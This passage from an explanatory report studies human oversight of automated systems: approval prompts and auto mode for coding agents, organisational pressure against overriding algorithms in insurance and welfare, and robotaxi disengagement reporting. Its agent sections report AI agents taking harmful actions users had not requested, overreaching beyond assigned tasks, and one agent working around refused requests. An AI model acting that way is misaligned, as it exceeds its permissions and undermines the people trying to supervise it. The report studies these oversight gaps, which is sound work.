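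Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so they may have refused about one prompt in seven regardless of what it contained. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both kinds of error for an earlier version of auto mode, which wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 routine actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted.

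Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything, but he points out in a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. Anthropic had described the earlier version as "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

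Records of real use are consistent with the experiment. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval, the agent took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. These records are weaker evidence than the experiment because an AI model graded the harm and people may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

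Users with their own data at stake may well catch more than 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, but they would have to catch several times that share before an organisation could rely on their approval as a safeguard.

### What the 3 per cent contains

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 proposes something dangerous. A user who rejects 3 per cent of prompts will reject 30 of every 1,000, and at least 29 of those will be harmless. If she catches dangerous prompts as often as the testers did, she will reject about 220 prompts for each dangerous one she stops. Her rejection rate is almost no guide to how many dangerous prompts she catches. If she went from catching none of them to catching all of them, and otherwise behaved the same, the rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points.

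This calculation combines figures from different groups. The 3 per cent comes from Claude Code's users and the 13.6 per cent from the paid testers. Nobody has measured the users' catch rate, and the one in 1,000 is an assumption.

The other 29 rejections are not necessarily mistakes. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they stepped in while an agent was working. The most common reason, given by 65 per cent, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34 per cent mentioned a risky or destructive command. A developer who has a lot of control over what the agent builds can therefore still have very little control over whether it does damage.

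Rejecting an agent's request also doesn't guarantee that the agent will respect the refusal. One of the 18 practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) refused several requests while debugging. The agent stopped asking and tried another approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. The log would show several rejections even if the agent had done what the user was trying to prevent.

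The 97 per cent approval rate excludes the many actions that never produce a prompt. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let the agent run certain commands without asking, according to Anthropic. Many of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows every command starting with "python" lets the agent do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. OpenAI found the same "python" rule among a "sizable minority" of users in its internal traffic.

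### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Many developers admit that they do not read every request. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the permission questions in a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48 per cent believed they read requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). About three quarters said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely. But people have to look at a request to notice that it needs closer checking, and the testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands.

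Wu and colleagues found that 61 per cent of developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Wu and colleagues suggest that actions are harder to judge than code. A developer can reread finished code, but has to predict an action's effects before it happens, in the middle of other work.

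Of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. Differences in how much they used agents did not explain the gap. Some of the habits developers reported are reasonable. For example, approving a familiar command without reading it does little harm if the agent is working on a disposable copy of the project.

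### From approving to interrupting

People who stop approving each step may instead supervise by watching the agent and interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined this in Claude Code's usage records. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, where a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

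Anthropic's explanation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company sees the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. This is plausible, and 57 per cent of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

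Total intervention may still have fallen. Suppose a turn contains five prompts and a new user rejects each with a probability of 3 per cent. She would reject at least one prompt in about 14 per cent of turns, in addition to the 5 per cent she interrupts. An experienced user who approves every prompt automatically and interrupts 9 per cent of turns would interrupt almost twice as often as she does, but intervene about half as often overall. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news article about the study, notes that even experienced users leave more than 90 per cent of the agent's work uninterrupted.

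In a sample of 500,000 interruptions that Anthropic had its Claude model classify, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent). Another 17 per cent of interruptions came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and 7 per cent from users who had already received enough help. These reasons do not suggest that users mainly catch dangers. Users also interrupt after the agent has begun to act, which is usually soon enough for a bad edit but may be too late for a deletion.

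The comparison between new and experienced users has other weaknesses. It covers people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the February study was using the tool about five times a day. These heavy users may have differed from casual users from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that they may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings steered newcomers towards approving each action.

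Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same months, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, as judged by Claude. The drop in interventions could reflect a better agent, less attentive staff or both.

These data show that people supervise differently, but not that they supervise better. To test that, researchers would need to know how many harmful actions occurred under each approach and what share users stopped in time. The survey by Wu and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that supervision improved. Developers who gave agents more freedom tended to approve more actions without close review and were no more likely to use other safeguards. Only 20 per cent of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

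### Rules that users write in advance

A user could also set the agent's permissions once, before it starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as managing a calendar and travelling to an airport. Seven of the actions, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

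One group approved or denied every action. For another, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant, including all seven that overreached. The remaining group chose a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

| Design | Participants | Overreaching actions blocked | Prompts per person | Overreach prompts approved |
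|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| Model allows or refers | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| Rules written in advance | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 66.8% |

The rules gave the weakest protection, mostly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when prompted, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. Even for private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked every overreaching action of that kind without blocking anything the task required.

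It is unclear why this group approved more. People who chose "never" for a type of action did not see prompts for it, so those who did see them may have been more permissive. That can't explain the lower share of actions blocked overall, which includes actions stopped by "never" rules. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, but the result was similar when these later recruits were excluded. The gap between the rule-writers and those who approved actions one by one remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the gap between the rule-writers and the model-assisted group did not.

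The people who approved every action did much better than Anthropic's testers. They blocked about 60 per cent of the overreaching actions and only 6 per cent of the required ones, which implies a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 1.8. It helped that the prompts described each action in plain language, that there were only 18, and that more than a third concerned something outside the task. The overreaching actions were also milder than the dangerous commands the testers faced, and sometimes welcome. For example, 30 of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which the task had not called for. The simulation put none of their own money or messages at risk, so they might have been stricter in real life.

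Participants reported a high sense of control under all three designs, and the rule-writers did not differ reliably from the others. Their sense of control therefore did not reflect how much overreach they stopped. Counting rejections would also have been misleading, because "never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions without anyone rejecting a prompt.

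## How do organisations discourage people from overriding the algorithm?

An employee who overrides her employer's software may have to justify herself to a manager, miss a performance target or take the blame if she is wrong, whereas a programmer who refuses an AI agent's request loses little more than time. Fear of these consequences can lead the employee to follow recommendations she believes are mistaken. Her override rate then falls, even if she can spot errors as well as before.

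### When overriding pays

Suppose the benefits officer has read a claim and thinks there is a probability *p* that the software's recommendation is wrong. She faces a penalty of 5 if she overrides it and is mistaken, a penalty of 1 if she follows it and it is wrong, and no penalty if her decision is correct.

Overriding has an expected cost of 5(1 − *p*), because she is mistaken with probability 1 − *p*. Following has an expected cost of *p*. Overriding is therefore cheaper only when

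5(1 − *p*) < *p*

5 < 6*p*

*p* > 5/6, or about 83 per cent

An officer who thinks a refusal is 80 per cent likely to be wrong will still do better to sign it if her penalty for a wrong override is more than four times her penalty for following a wrong recommendation. More generally, if these penalties are *F* and *M*, she does better to override when *p*, the probability that the recommendation is wrong, is above *F*/(*F* + *M*). The threshold is 50 per cent when the penalties are equal.

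The average penalties can be this unequal even if her manager treats both mistakes alike. Suppose the penalty for either mistake is 10 if someone discovers it. Overrides stand out in the log, so her manager discovers half of the wrong ones, and the average penalty for a wrong override is 5. Claimants often give up when the office wrongly refuses them, so someone discovers only one in ten of the mistakes she makes by agreeing with the software, and the average penalty for those is 1.

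The table applies three cost ratios to the same officer and 1,000 claims. It uses the earlier bell-curve model, with a machine that is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and an officer whose sensitivity (*d′*) is 2.

| Cost of a wrong override : cost of a missed error | She overrides when *p* is above | Errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 5 | 17% | 76 of 100 | 88 of 900 | 16.4% |
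| 1 : 1 | 50% | 46 of 100 | 16 of 900 | 6.2% |
| 5 : 1 | 83% | 18 of 100 | 2 of 900 | 2.0% |

The first row might reflect the interests of claimants, for whom a wrong refusal can mean unpaid rent. The last row reflects the officer's own interests, and she leaves 82 of the machine's errors in place. Her override rate is 2 per cent, or 20 in 1,000 claims. An officer would have the same rate if the machine were wrong in only 2 per cent of cases and she corrected every error and overturned nothing else.

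The model leaves out conscience. An officer who would feel guilty about a wrong refusal has a higher *M* and will object sooner, so the same pressure affects some people more than others.

### Making disagreement expensive

Some costs fall on every override, including the correct ones. If the officer must write a justification whenever she disagrees, and this costs her *k*, overriding pays only when

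*k* + 5(1 − *p*) < *p*

With a *k* of 0.5, the threshold rises from 83 to 92 per cent. With a *k* of 1, overriding never leaves her better off, even if she is certain that the machine is wrong, because filling in the form is as bad for her as the mistake would be. This is true however mildly her manager treats wrong overrides.

Requiring a supervisor's approval for overrides works in the same way, and also lets the supervisor refuse. Heavy caseloads raise *k* even without a rule. If an officer has 2.4 minutes for each claim and needs 12 minutes to document an override, each override takes up the time for five claims. A target for how far staff may deviate from the software penalises correct overrides as much as wrong ones. Disciplining staff for wrong overrides raises *F*. *M* falls if an officer can say that she followed the official tool, as Albright thinks Kentucky's judges could.

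Requiring a written justification does not always deter people from overriding the algorithm. Kentucky's judges had to give one, but the typical judge still overruled the recommendation more than half the time. Judges have no line manager to reprimand them, and writing a short reason may take only a moment. The same requirement could deter an employee much more if she expects her manager to read what she writes.

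### naviHealth's targets

The company naviHealth combined several of these pressures, according to former staff. It manages care for insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public health insurance for older people. UnitedHealth Group, the country's largest health insurer, bought it in 2020. naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of 6 million earlier patients to estimate how many days they will need in a nursing home.

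*Finalist* (Ross and Herman, 2023), the Pulitzer Prize website's reprint of an investigation for the health news outlet STAT, describes internal documents that set targets for naviHealth's case managers. In 2022, case managers had to keep patients' stays within 3 per cent of the days the algorithm projected, and in 2023 within less than 1 per cent. The target applied to each case manager's patients as a group, so if the algorithm projected 100 days in total for ten patients, together they could stay no more than 101.

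The 1 per cent limit left very little room to disagree with the algorithm. One case manager had 27 patients, and the algorithm projected a 17-day stay for one of them. If all 27 had the same projection, their stays would total 459 days, and the limit would allow fewer than five extra days. One patient who needed another week of intravenous antibiotics would exceed it, unless others left early. The 2023 target counted short stays, in which patients soon went back to hospital or chose to recover at home, so these could offset some long ones.

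The target therefore limited net extra days, which is different from limiting the override rate. A case manager could depart from the algorithm for every patient and still meet the target if the days she added and the days she cut cancelled out. But only extra days counted against her, so the target discouraged her from overriding the algorithm to give a patient a longer stay.

Former case managers told Ross and Herman that they could be disciplined or fired for missing the target, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One of them, Amber Lynch, said that naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target. The company also cited late paperwork, which she blamed on her caseload, so it is unclear whether she would have been fired for missing the target alone.

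Other former staff described milder pressure. Managers objected when staff tried to extend a stay, and asked those who did so repeatedly whether they needed retraining. When a patient appealed against a denial, managers wanted to know what had gone wrong. A training document suggested how staff could reply when a nursing home thought a patient was not safe to leave: "Why would this patient be any different?" naviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay.

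Staff who did object often failed to change the decision. In 2021, employees in at least two states complained that physician reviewers had ended payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, against the staff's recommendations. A supervisor replied that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The case managers whom Ross and Herman interviewed said that most of their requests for longer stays failed. Case managers who expect a refusal have less reason to risk missing their targets by asking.

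### The company's reply

naviHealth has always said that nH Predict is a guide for planning care and that it does not decide coverage. It told Ross and Herman that the 1 per cent target used company-wide data and was one of several performance measures, and that managers did not apply it to an individual patient's care. If a case manager missed it, supervisors would look into the reasons. The company does not dispute that the target existed, only what it led to.

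UnitedHealth Group's court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), gives a fuller defence. It states that naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, its name for the case managers, and 122 medical directors, who are physicians. According to the filing, coordinators can approve further care but cannot deny it. If they are unsure, they refer the case to a medical director, who decides by Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to plan for discharge and to help schedule their reviews.

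This would answer a claim that software issues the denials. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about pressure, because a coordinator influences the outcome when she chooses whether to approve more days or refer the patient to someone who may refuse. A length-of-stay target gives her a reason to refer. UnitedHealth Group agreed to produce documents showing that medical directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they denied, but that protects only the physician's decision from that pressure.

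At least one physician did use the algorithm's estimate. In 2019, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, nH Predict projected a 16.6-day stay for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. According to Ross and Herman, a naviHealth medical director cited that figure in asserting that she no longer qualified for care, and her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day. She could not yet dress herself or push a walker without help. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars. One case does not establish a general practice, but it appears to contradict the claim that the physicians never relied on the tool.

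When an insurer stops paying on the projected date, many patients have to leave at about that time, whether or not they have recovered. Close agreement between projected and actual stays therefore would not show that the projections were right. naviHealth could not point to any peer-reviewed study that compared its projections with what happened to patients.

### What the Senate and the courts have established

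*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, drew on more than 280,000 pages of documents from three insurers. It found that UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth Group's insurance arm, initially denied 8.7 per cent of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2019 and 22.7 per cent in 2022. For nursing homes, the share rose from 1.4 to 12.6 per cent. Its denial rate across all types of care hardly changed.

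These figures show that denials rose, but not that pressure on staff caused the rise. They cover requests to admit patients, whereas naviHealth's target concerned how long patients stayed. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not determine admissions. The subcommittee called the data troubling whether the decisions came from predictive technology or from human discretion. It took its account of the performance goals from press reports.

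The subcommittee did find that another UnitedHealthcare tool had changed reviewers' decisions. In early tests, an "auto authorization model" made reviews faster and increased denials. According to the minutes of a company meeting, denials rose because the original reviewers had missed some evidence. If so, the extra denials may have been correct. Clinicians still appear to have made every denial, so a record of who signed them would not have shown the tool's influence.

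Families of patients are suing UnitedHealth Group and naviHealth in Minnesota in a proposed class action that began in November 2023. Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) repeats their allegation that the companies do not let employees deviate from the nH Predict algorithm, and that they discipline or dismiss those who do. The companies deny this in UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September.

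The plaintiffs also allege that more than 80 per cent of denials of prior authorisation were reversed on appeal, which the companies dispute. Even if the figure is right, it is not the error rate for all denials, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. The Senate report cites a government audit that sampled denials by Medicare Advantage insurers in 2019, including those that nobody had appealed. The auditors found that the insurers should have approved 13 per cent of the denied requests.

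In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the families' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims proceed, which depend on whether the insurer kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

In its *Order* (2026) of 9 March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required the companies to produce records, going back to November 2017, of how they evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors. The magistrate judge found the records "directly relevant", although UnitedHealth Group had argued that coordinators' targets were irrelevant because coordinators cannot deny care. She also ordered the companies to produce documents on whether they designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, but did not require them to produce its source code.

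The order determines what evidence the plaintiffs may see. It does not determine whether nH Predict made coverage decisions or whether managers punished anyone for deviating. On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed the companies to amend their defence and asked both sides to propose new deadlines. The case would have been ready for trial around December 2027 under the previous timetable, in the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026).

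### Poland's job centres

Staff may defer to software even without a numerical target. In the Polish job centres described at the start, clerks changed fewer than 1 result in 100, mostly because they lacked time, but also because they feared their supervisors. In the model, a lack of time adds to the burden of every override, and fear of a supervisor adds to the penalty for wrong ones.

Unemployed people whom the software put in the third group could get very little help. A clerk who accepted a wrong result might never hear of it again. Many job centres wanted the government to change the software, so the low override rate did not mean they were happy with it.

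The Polish government abolished the profiling system in 2019 for a reason unrelated to overrides. The country's human rights commissioner had challenged the system, and in 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal held that the rules on what data the system used belonged in an act of parliament, not in a ministerial regulation. The tribunal did not have to decide whether the clerks had any real control.

### How long did anyone look?

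Heavy caseloads are easier to prove than fear. An organisation can calculate the most time its reviewers could have spent on an average case without watching anyone work:

maximum average time per case = (reviewers × hours each) ÷ cases

The benefits officer has 40 hours for 1,000 claims, or 2.4 minutes per claim. The naviHealth case manager with 27 patients had at most 18 minutes a day for each, assuming an eight-hour day. This fell to 12 minutes a day in a week when the list grew to 40. That time had to cover paperwork, meetings and telephone calls as well as judgement.

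The next step is to time some careful reviews. If a proper check of a benefit claim takes 15 minutes, 1,000 claims take 250 hours, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. The officer can't check them all properly, whatever her override rate. The office would need at least six more officers, or far fewer claims.

The American insurer Cigna became the best-known example of extremely short reviews. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), a joint investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims in which the treatment did not match an approved diagnosis, and doctors signed the denials in batches. One doctor rejected about 60,000 claims in a month,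 which would have left her less than 10 seconds for each even if she had done nothing else for 160 working hours.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the process checked billing codes for common, low-cost procedures, helped pay doctors faster, and took place after treatment, so it did not deny anyone care. If the check only compared codes, many of the denials may have been correct under Cigna's policies. But this defence concerns the software's accuracy and the harm done by a denial, and gives no reason to think that the doctors' signatures added anything. A doctor cannot open and read a patient's record in 1.2 seconds.

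The same question applies to decisions to kill made with Lavender, a system used by the Israeli military in Gaza. Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender'*, an investigation published by +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers also said that a sample check had found the system right about 90 per cent of the time.

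The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Such a rule does not show how long analysts spent on each target. The officer described only his own work, so his account does not establish an average either.

At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews would take one person about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. At ten minutes each, they would take about 6,200 hours, but 30 people could finish them in about the same five weeks, so the number of reviews does not show that longer ones were impossible. What the officer checked matters as much as how long he took. Confirming that a target is male can catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man wrongly identified as a militant.

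Review times are much better for ruling out careful work than for proving it. A reviewer can leave a file open without reading it, and an average of two minutes may combine a few long reviews with hundreds of instant approvals. The full distribution is more informative, especially if the organisation compares simple cases with difficult ones. If the organisation sets a minimum of three minutes per file, staff may only learn to wait before they click.

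The calculation also depends on counting the right cases, which for naviHealth's physicians are the patients coordinators referred to them. If each of the 1,500 coordinators who review continuing stays referred one patient a day, 122 medical directors would have about 39 minutes per patient. If each coordinator referred five, the directors would have less than 8 minutes per patient.

### Protecting people who disagree

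Under the incentive model, organisations would discourage overrides less if they kept agreement rates and deviation targets out of performance reviews and required reasons for some approvals as well as for overrides. If the benefits officer had to justify every decision, *k* would apply to both options and her threshold would return to 83 per cent. Justifying 1,000 decisions a week would take too long, but the office could ask for reasons for a random sample of approvals.

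Organisations can also re-examine approvals as often as overrides. In the earlier example, the officer's manager discovered half of her wrong overrides but only a tenth of the errors she let through. If the manager discovered both kinds of mistake equally often and treated them alike, her threshold for overriding would fall from 83 to 50 per cent, and her catch rate in the table would rise from 18 to 46 per cent. Her wrong overrides would also rise from 2 to 16, and she would stop making them if managers still punished each one.

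Experimental evidence supports holding people responsible for accuracy. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students carry out simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who knew they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors caused by relying on the aid. The students had no jobs to lose, so the result does not show that the same approach would work for an employee whose manager wants her to agree with the algorithm.

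The Senate subcommittee recommended stronger rules to keep predictive technology from unduly influencing insurers' reviewers, who "may face pressure to rubber-stamp" its recommendations. The subcommittee did not test whether such rules would change decisions. A minimum number of overrides would not be a good safeguard, because a reviewer could meet it by overturning cases at random.

An organisation could look for suppressed disagreement by letting reviewers confidentially record what they would have decided if the choice had been theirs alone. If the benefits officer privately disagreed with 10 per cent of recommendations but overrode only 2 per cent, her override rate would mostly reflect pressure. If both figures were 2 per cent, pressure would be a less likely explanation for her low override rate, provided she trusted the promise of confidentiality. Someone would still have to check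 the claims to find out whether the recommendations were right.

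## What did robotaxi disengagement reports measure?

From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their disengagements each year, meaning how often their safety drivers took over. The state published these reports, which gave the companies their own reason to want few interventions. Journalists ranked the companies by miles per disengagement, which is a company's test miles divided by its disengagements.

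### The rule from 2014

The requirement applied to every company with a permit to test on California's public roads, with or without a driver in the car. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a company had to report that a car had left autonomous mode if the technology had failed, or if safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. For driverless cars, the second condition covered any deactivation needed to protect the car, its occupants or the public.

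Each report covered the year to 30 November. Companies had to describe in plain language what caused each disengagement, give the type of road, and state whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated it. They also listed the miles each car drove in autonomous mode each month.

Test cars in California covered more than 9 million miles from December 2024 to November 2025, the last full year, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles press release *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). That total excludes simulation, private roads, tests in other states and all driving under a deployment permit, which companies need for commercial service.

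The last omission became the most important as robotaxis moved from testing to carrying paying passengers. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, its fleet drives as far in two and a half weeks as all of California's test cars did in a year, though not all of Waymo's miles are in California.

### Why miles per disengagement misled

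For 2018, Waymo reported one disengagement about every 11,000 miles, and Apple, which was then developing a self-driving car, reported one about every 1.1 miles. In July of that year, Apple adopted a narrower definition that covered only "important" disengagements, and under it had one about every 2,000 miles. Apple's cars may have improved during the year, but improvement is very unlikely to explain a 1,800-fold difference.

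The rule left room for such differences because someone had to judge whether safety had "required" a takeover. A driver who brakes when a cyclist wobbles cannot know whether the car would have responded safely on its own. Her employer could later replay the scene in a simulator and leave the takeover out of its report if the simulated car carried on safely. Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, described using simulation this way in its first report. This is a fair reading of the rule, but the result depends on the company's own software, including its prediction of what the cyclist would have done next.

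California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the rules that replaced the old one, describes the old rule as covering reports of "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". The old rule's definition was much narrower, so a company that followed the DMV's later description would have reported many more disengagements than one that followed the text.

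Safety drivers also differ. Suppose two of them each supervise the same model of car for 100,000 miles, and each car makes 20 dangerous mistakes.

| | Cautious driver | Relaxed driver |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous mistakes by the car | 20 | 20 |
| Mistakes the driver stops | 20 | 15 |
| Unnecessary takeovers | 180 | 10 |
| Miles per disengagement, counting every takeover | 500 | 4,000 |
| Miles per disengagement, counting only necessary takeovers | 5,000 | 6,667 |

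If the company counts every takeover, the car with the cautious driver looks eight times worse, even though she stopped every dangerous mistake. Excluding unnecessary takeovers removes the penalty for caution, but the relaxed driver still gets the better score, because each danger she misses means one fewer disengagement. Some of those dangers will appear in crash reports, but others will end in near misses that nobody records.

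Companies also chose where to test. A car on a quiet suburban road meets fewer double-parked lorries than one in central San Francisco, so a company could improve its score by changing its routes, and one that deliberately tested new software in difficult places would look worse. Companies reported the type of road for disengagements but did not have to break down their miles in the same way, so readers could not calculate a separate rate for city streets.

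The DMV said it had not designed the reports for comparing companies. Comparing one company's reports over time is safer, but only if its routes, drivers and criteria stay the same. For judging human oversight, the most useful entry was probably who initiated the disengagement. When a car detects its own fault and hands over control, the event shows little about whether the driver was watching. A takeover initiated by the driver shows that she was paying attention at that moment, whether or not she needed to act.

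### What California counts now

The DMV first tried to improve the reports. On 25 April 2025, it proposed making them monthly and barring companies from using simulation to justify leaving out takeovers. Companies collectively opposed any expansion, arguing that other measures were more closely related to safety.

The department accepted much of this argument. The draft it published that December replaced the reporting of disengagements with the reporting of system failures. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* attributes this change to comments about the burden of reporting routine deactivations. The final rules kept the change. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced their adoption on 28 April 2026, with some provisions taking effect immediately and others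 over the following months.

Companies now have to report three main kinds of event in place of disengagements:

- A system failure is a malfunction or degradation that prevents the automated system from driving reliably. The final statement limits this requirement to cases where a test driver takes over in response.
- An immobilisation occurs when a driverless car stops and needs manual intervention, for example from someone who gets in and drives it away.
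- A hard-braking event, as the department defined it in February 2026, is a loss of at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles an hour) during a test. The car must decelerate by more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles an hour or more.

Reports of immobilisations and total mileage also cover commercial service, which the disengagement reports left out. Police can also issue a notice to a company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, and the company must report that notice.

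The department said it abandoned disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The reports mixed malfunctions with takeovers that drivers made out of caution or for routine reasons. This is a good reason to stop using them to judge cars, but the new measures reveal less about the people supervising the cars. If a safety driver stopped a car from running a red light, her takeover clearly met the old definition. Under the new one, it may not count as a system failure if every component was working and the software made a bad decision.

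Such a takeover might appear as a hard-braking event instead. But the final rules dropped a proposed requirement to describe the cause of each event, because companies would have had to review the events by hand. Braking for a child will therefore count the same as braking for a shadow, unless the department uses its power to ask for details.

### Advice for cars without a driver

A commercial robotaxi has remote assistance but no safety driver. When a Waymo car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a pool of remote workers, and the system assigns one certified for that type of question. The worker may check whether a passenger has left the car dirty, answer a question about the road, or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car continues to drive itself in the meantime, and often resolves the problem before the worker replies.

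The car can also reject a remote worker's advice. In one of Waymo's examples, a worker proposed a path and the car waited to take it because a cyclist was about to cross. This reverses the arrangement in the benefits office, where the machine recommends and the officer decides.

Remote advice leaves the car in autonomous mode, so it would not normally have counted as a disengagement. This may explain a discrepancy raised in a letter from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). A former Waymo remote operator reportedly said in 2021 that he had to intervene about 30 times a day, but Waymo reported only 21 disengagements for all of 2020, over more than 600,000 miles. The operator may also have been helping cars outside California. Markey called the reason for the discrepancy unclear.

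On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven companies that operate self-driving vehicles to ask how often their vehicles requested remote assistance, per mile or per trip, and in what share of cases a person's input changed the vehicle's driving plan. The second question matters because a worker who only confirms what the car was about to do has intervened much less than one who redirects it. All seven declined to disclose how often remote workers help their cars, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on the investigation.

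Interiano (2026), replying for the self-driving truck company Aurora in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that the frequency "varies". May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, said that publishing the numbers could mislead people because companies do not measure the frequency in a standard way. California's experience showed that this is a reasonable objection to ranking companies, but a common definition would address it.

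Motional, another robotaxi developer, disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent. The total number of interactions would have fallen by almost nine tenths if other kinds stayed as common as before, but would not have fallen at all if they became more than nine times as common.

Tesla did not answer the question about frequency. This omission matters more for Tesla because its remote workers can drive the car as well as advise it. They may take direct control as a last resort, once the car has stopped or nearly stopped, and the software limits them to 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but said it had never used the tool outside training. A single count that combined answers to questions, suggested routes and remote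 driving would therefore hide large differences in how much control people had.

Waymo gave the fullest explanation for withholding its figures. It told Markey in a letter that software improvements have "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of them before a worker answers. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is therefore "not material" to understanding how well the system drives, and that publishing it would help competitors.

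If most requests need no answer, Waymo is right that they are a poor measure of human intervention. But Markey had also asked how often a person's input changed the car's plan, and Waymo withheld that as well. Waymo gave no starting figure, current figure or date for the claimed fall in requests, so nobody outside the company can check it or tell how large it was. A car may also send fewer requests either because it drives better or because engineers set it to request help less readily.

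### How much attention could Waymo's workers give?

Waymo did disclose enough to calculate a limit on human attention. In February 2026 it had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time, and its cars drove more than 4 million miles a week. A week has 604,800 seconds, so the most time the workers could have spent per mile was

70 × 604,800 ÷ 4,000,000 ≈ 10.6 seconds

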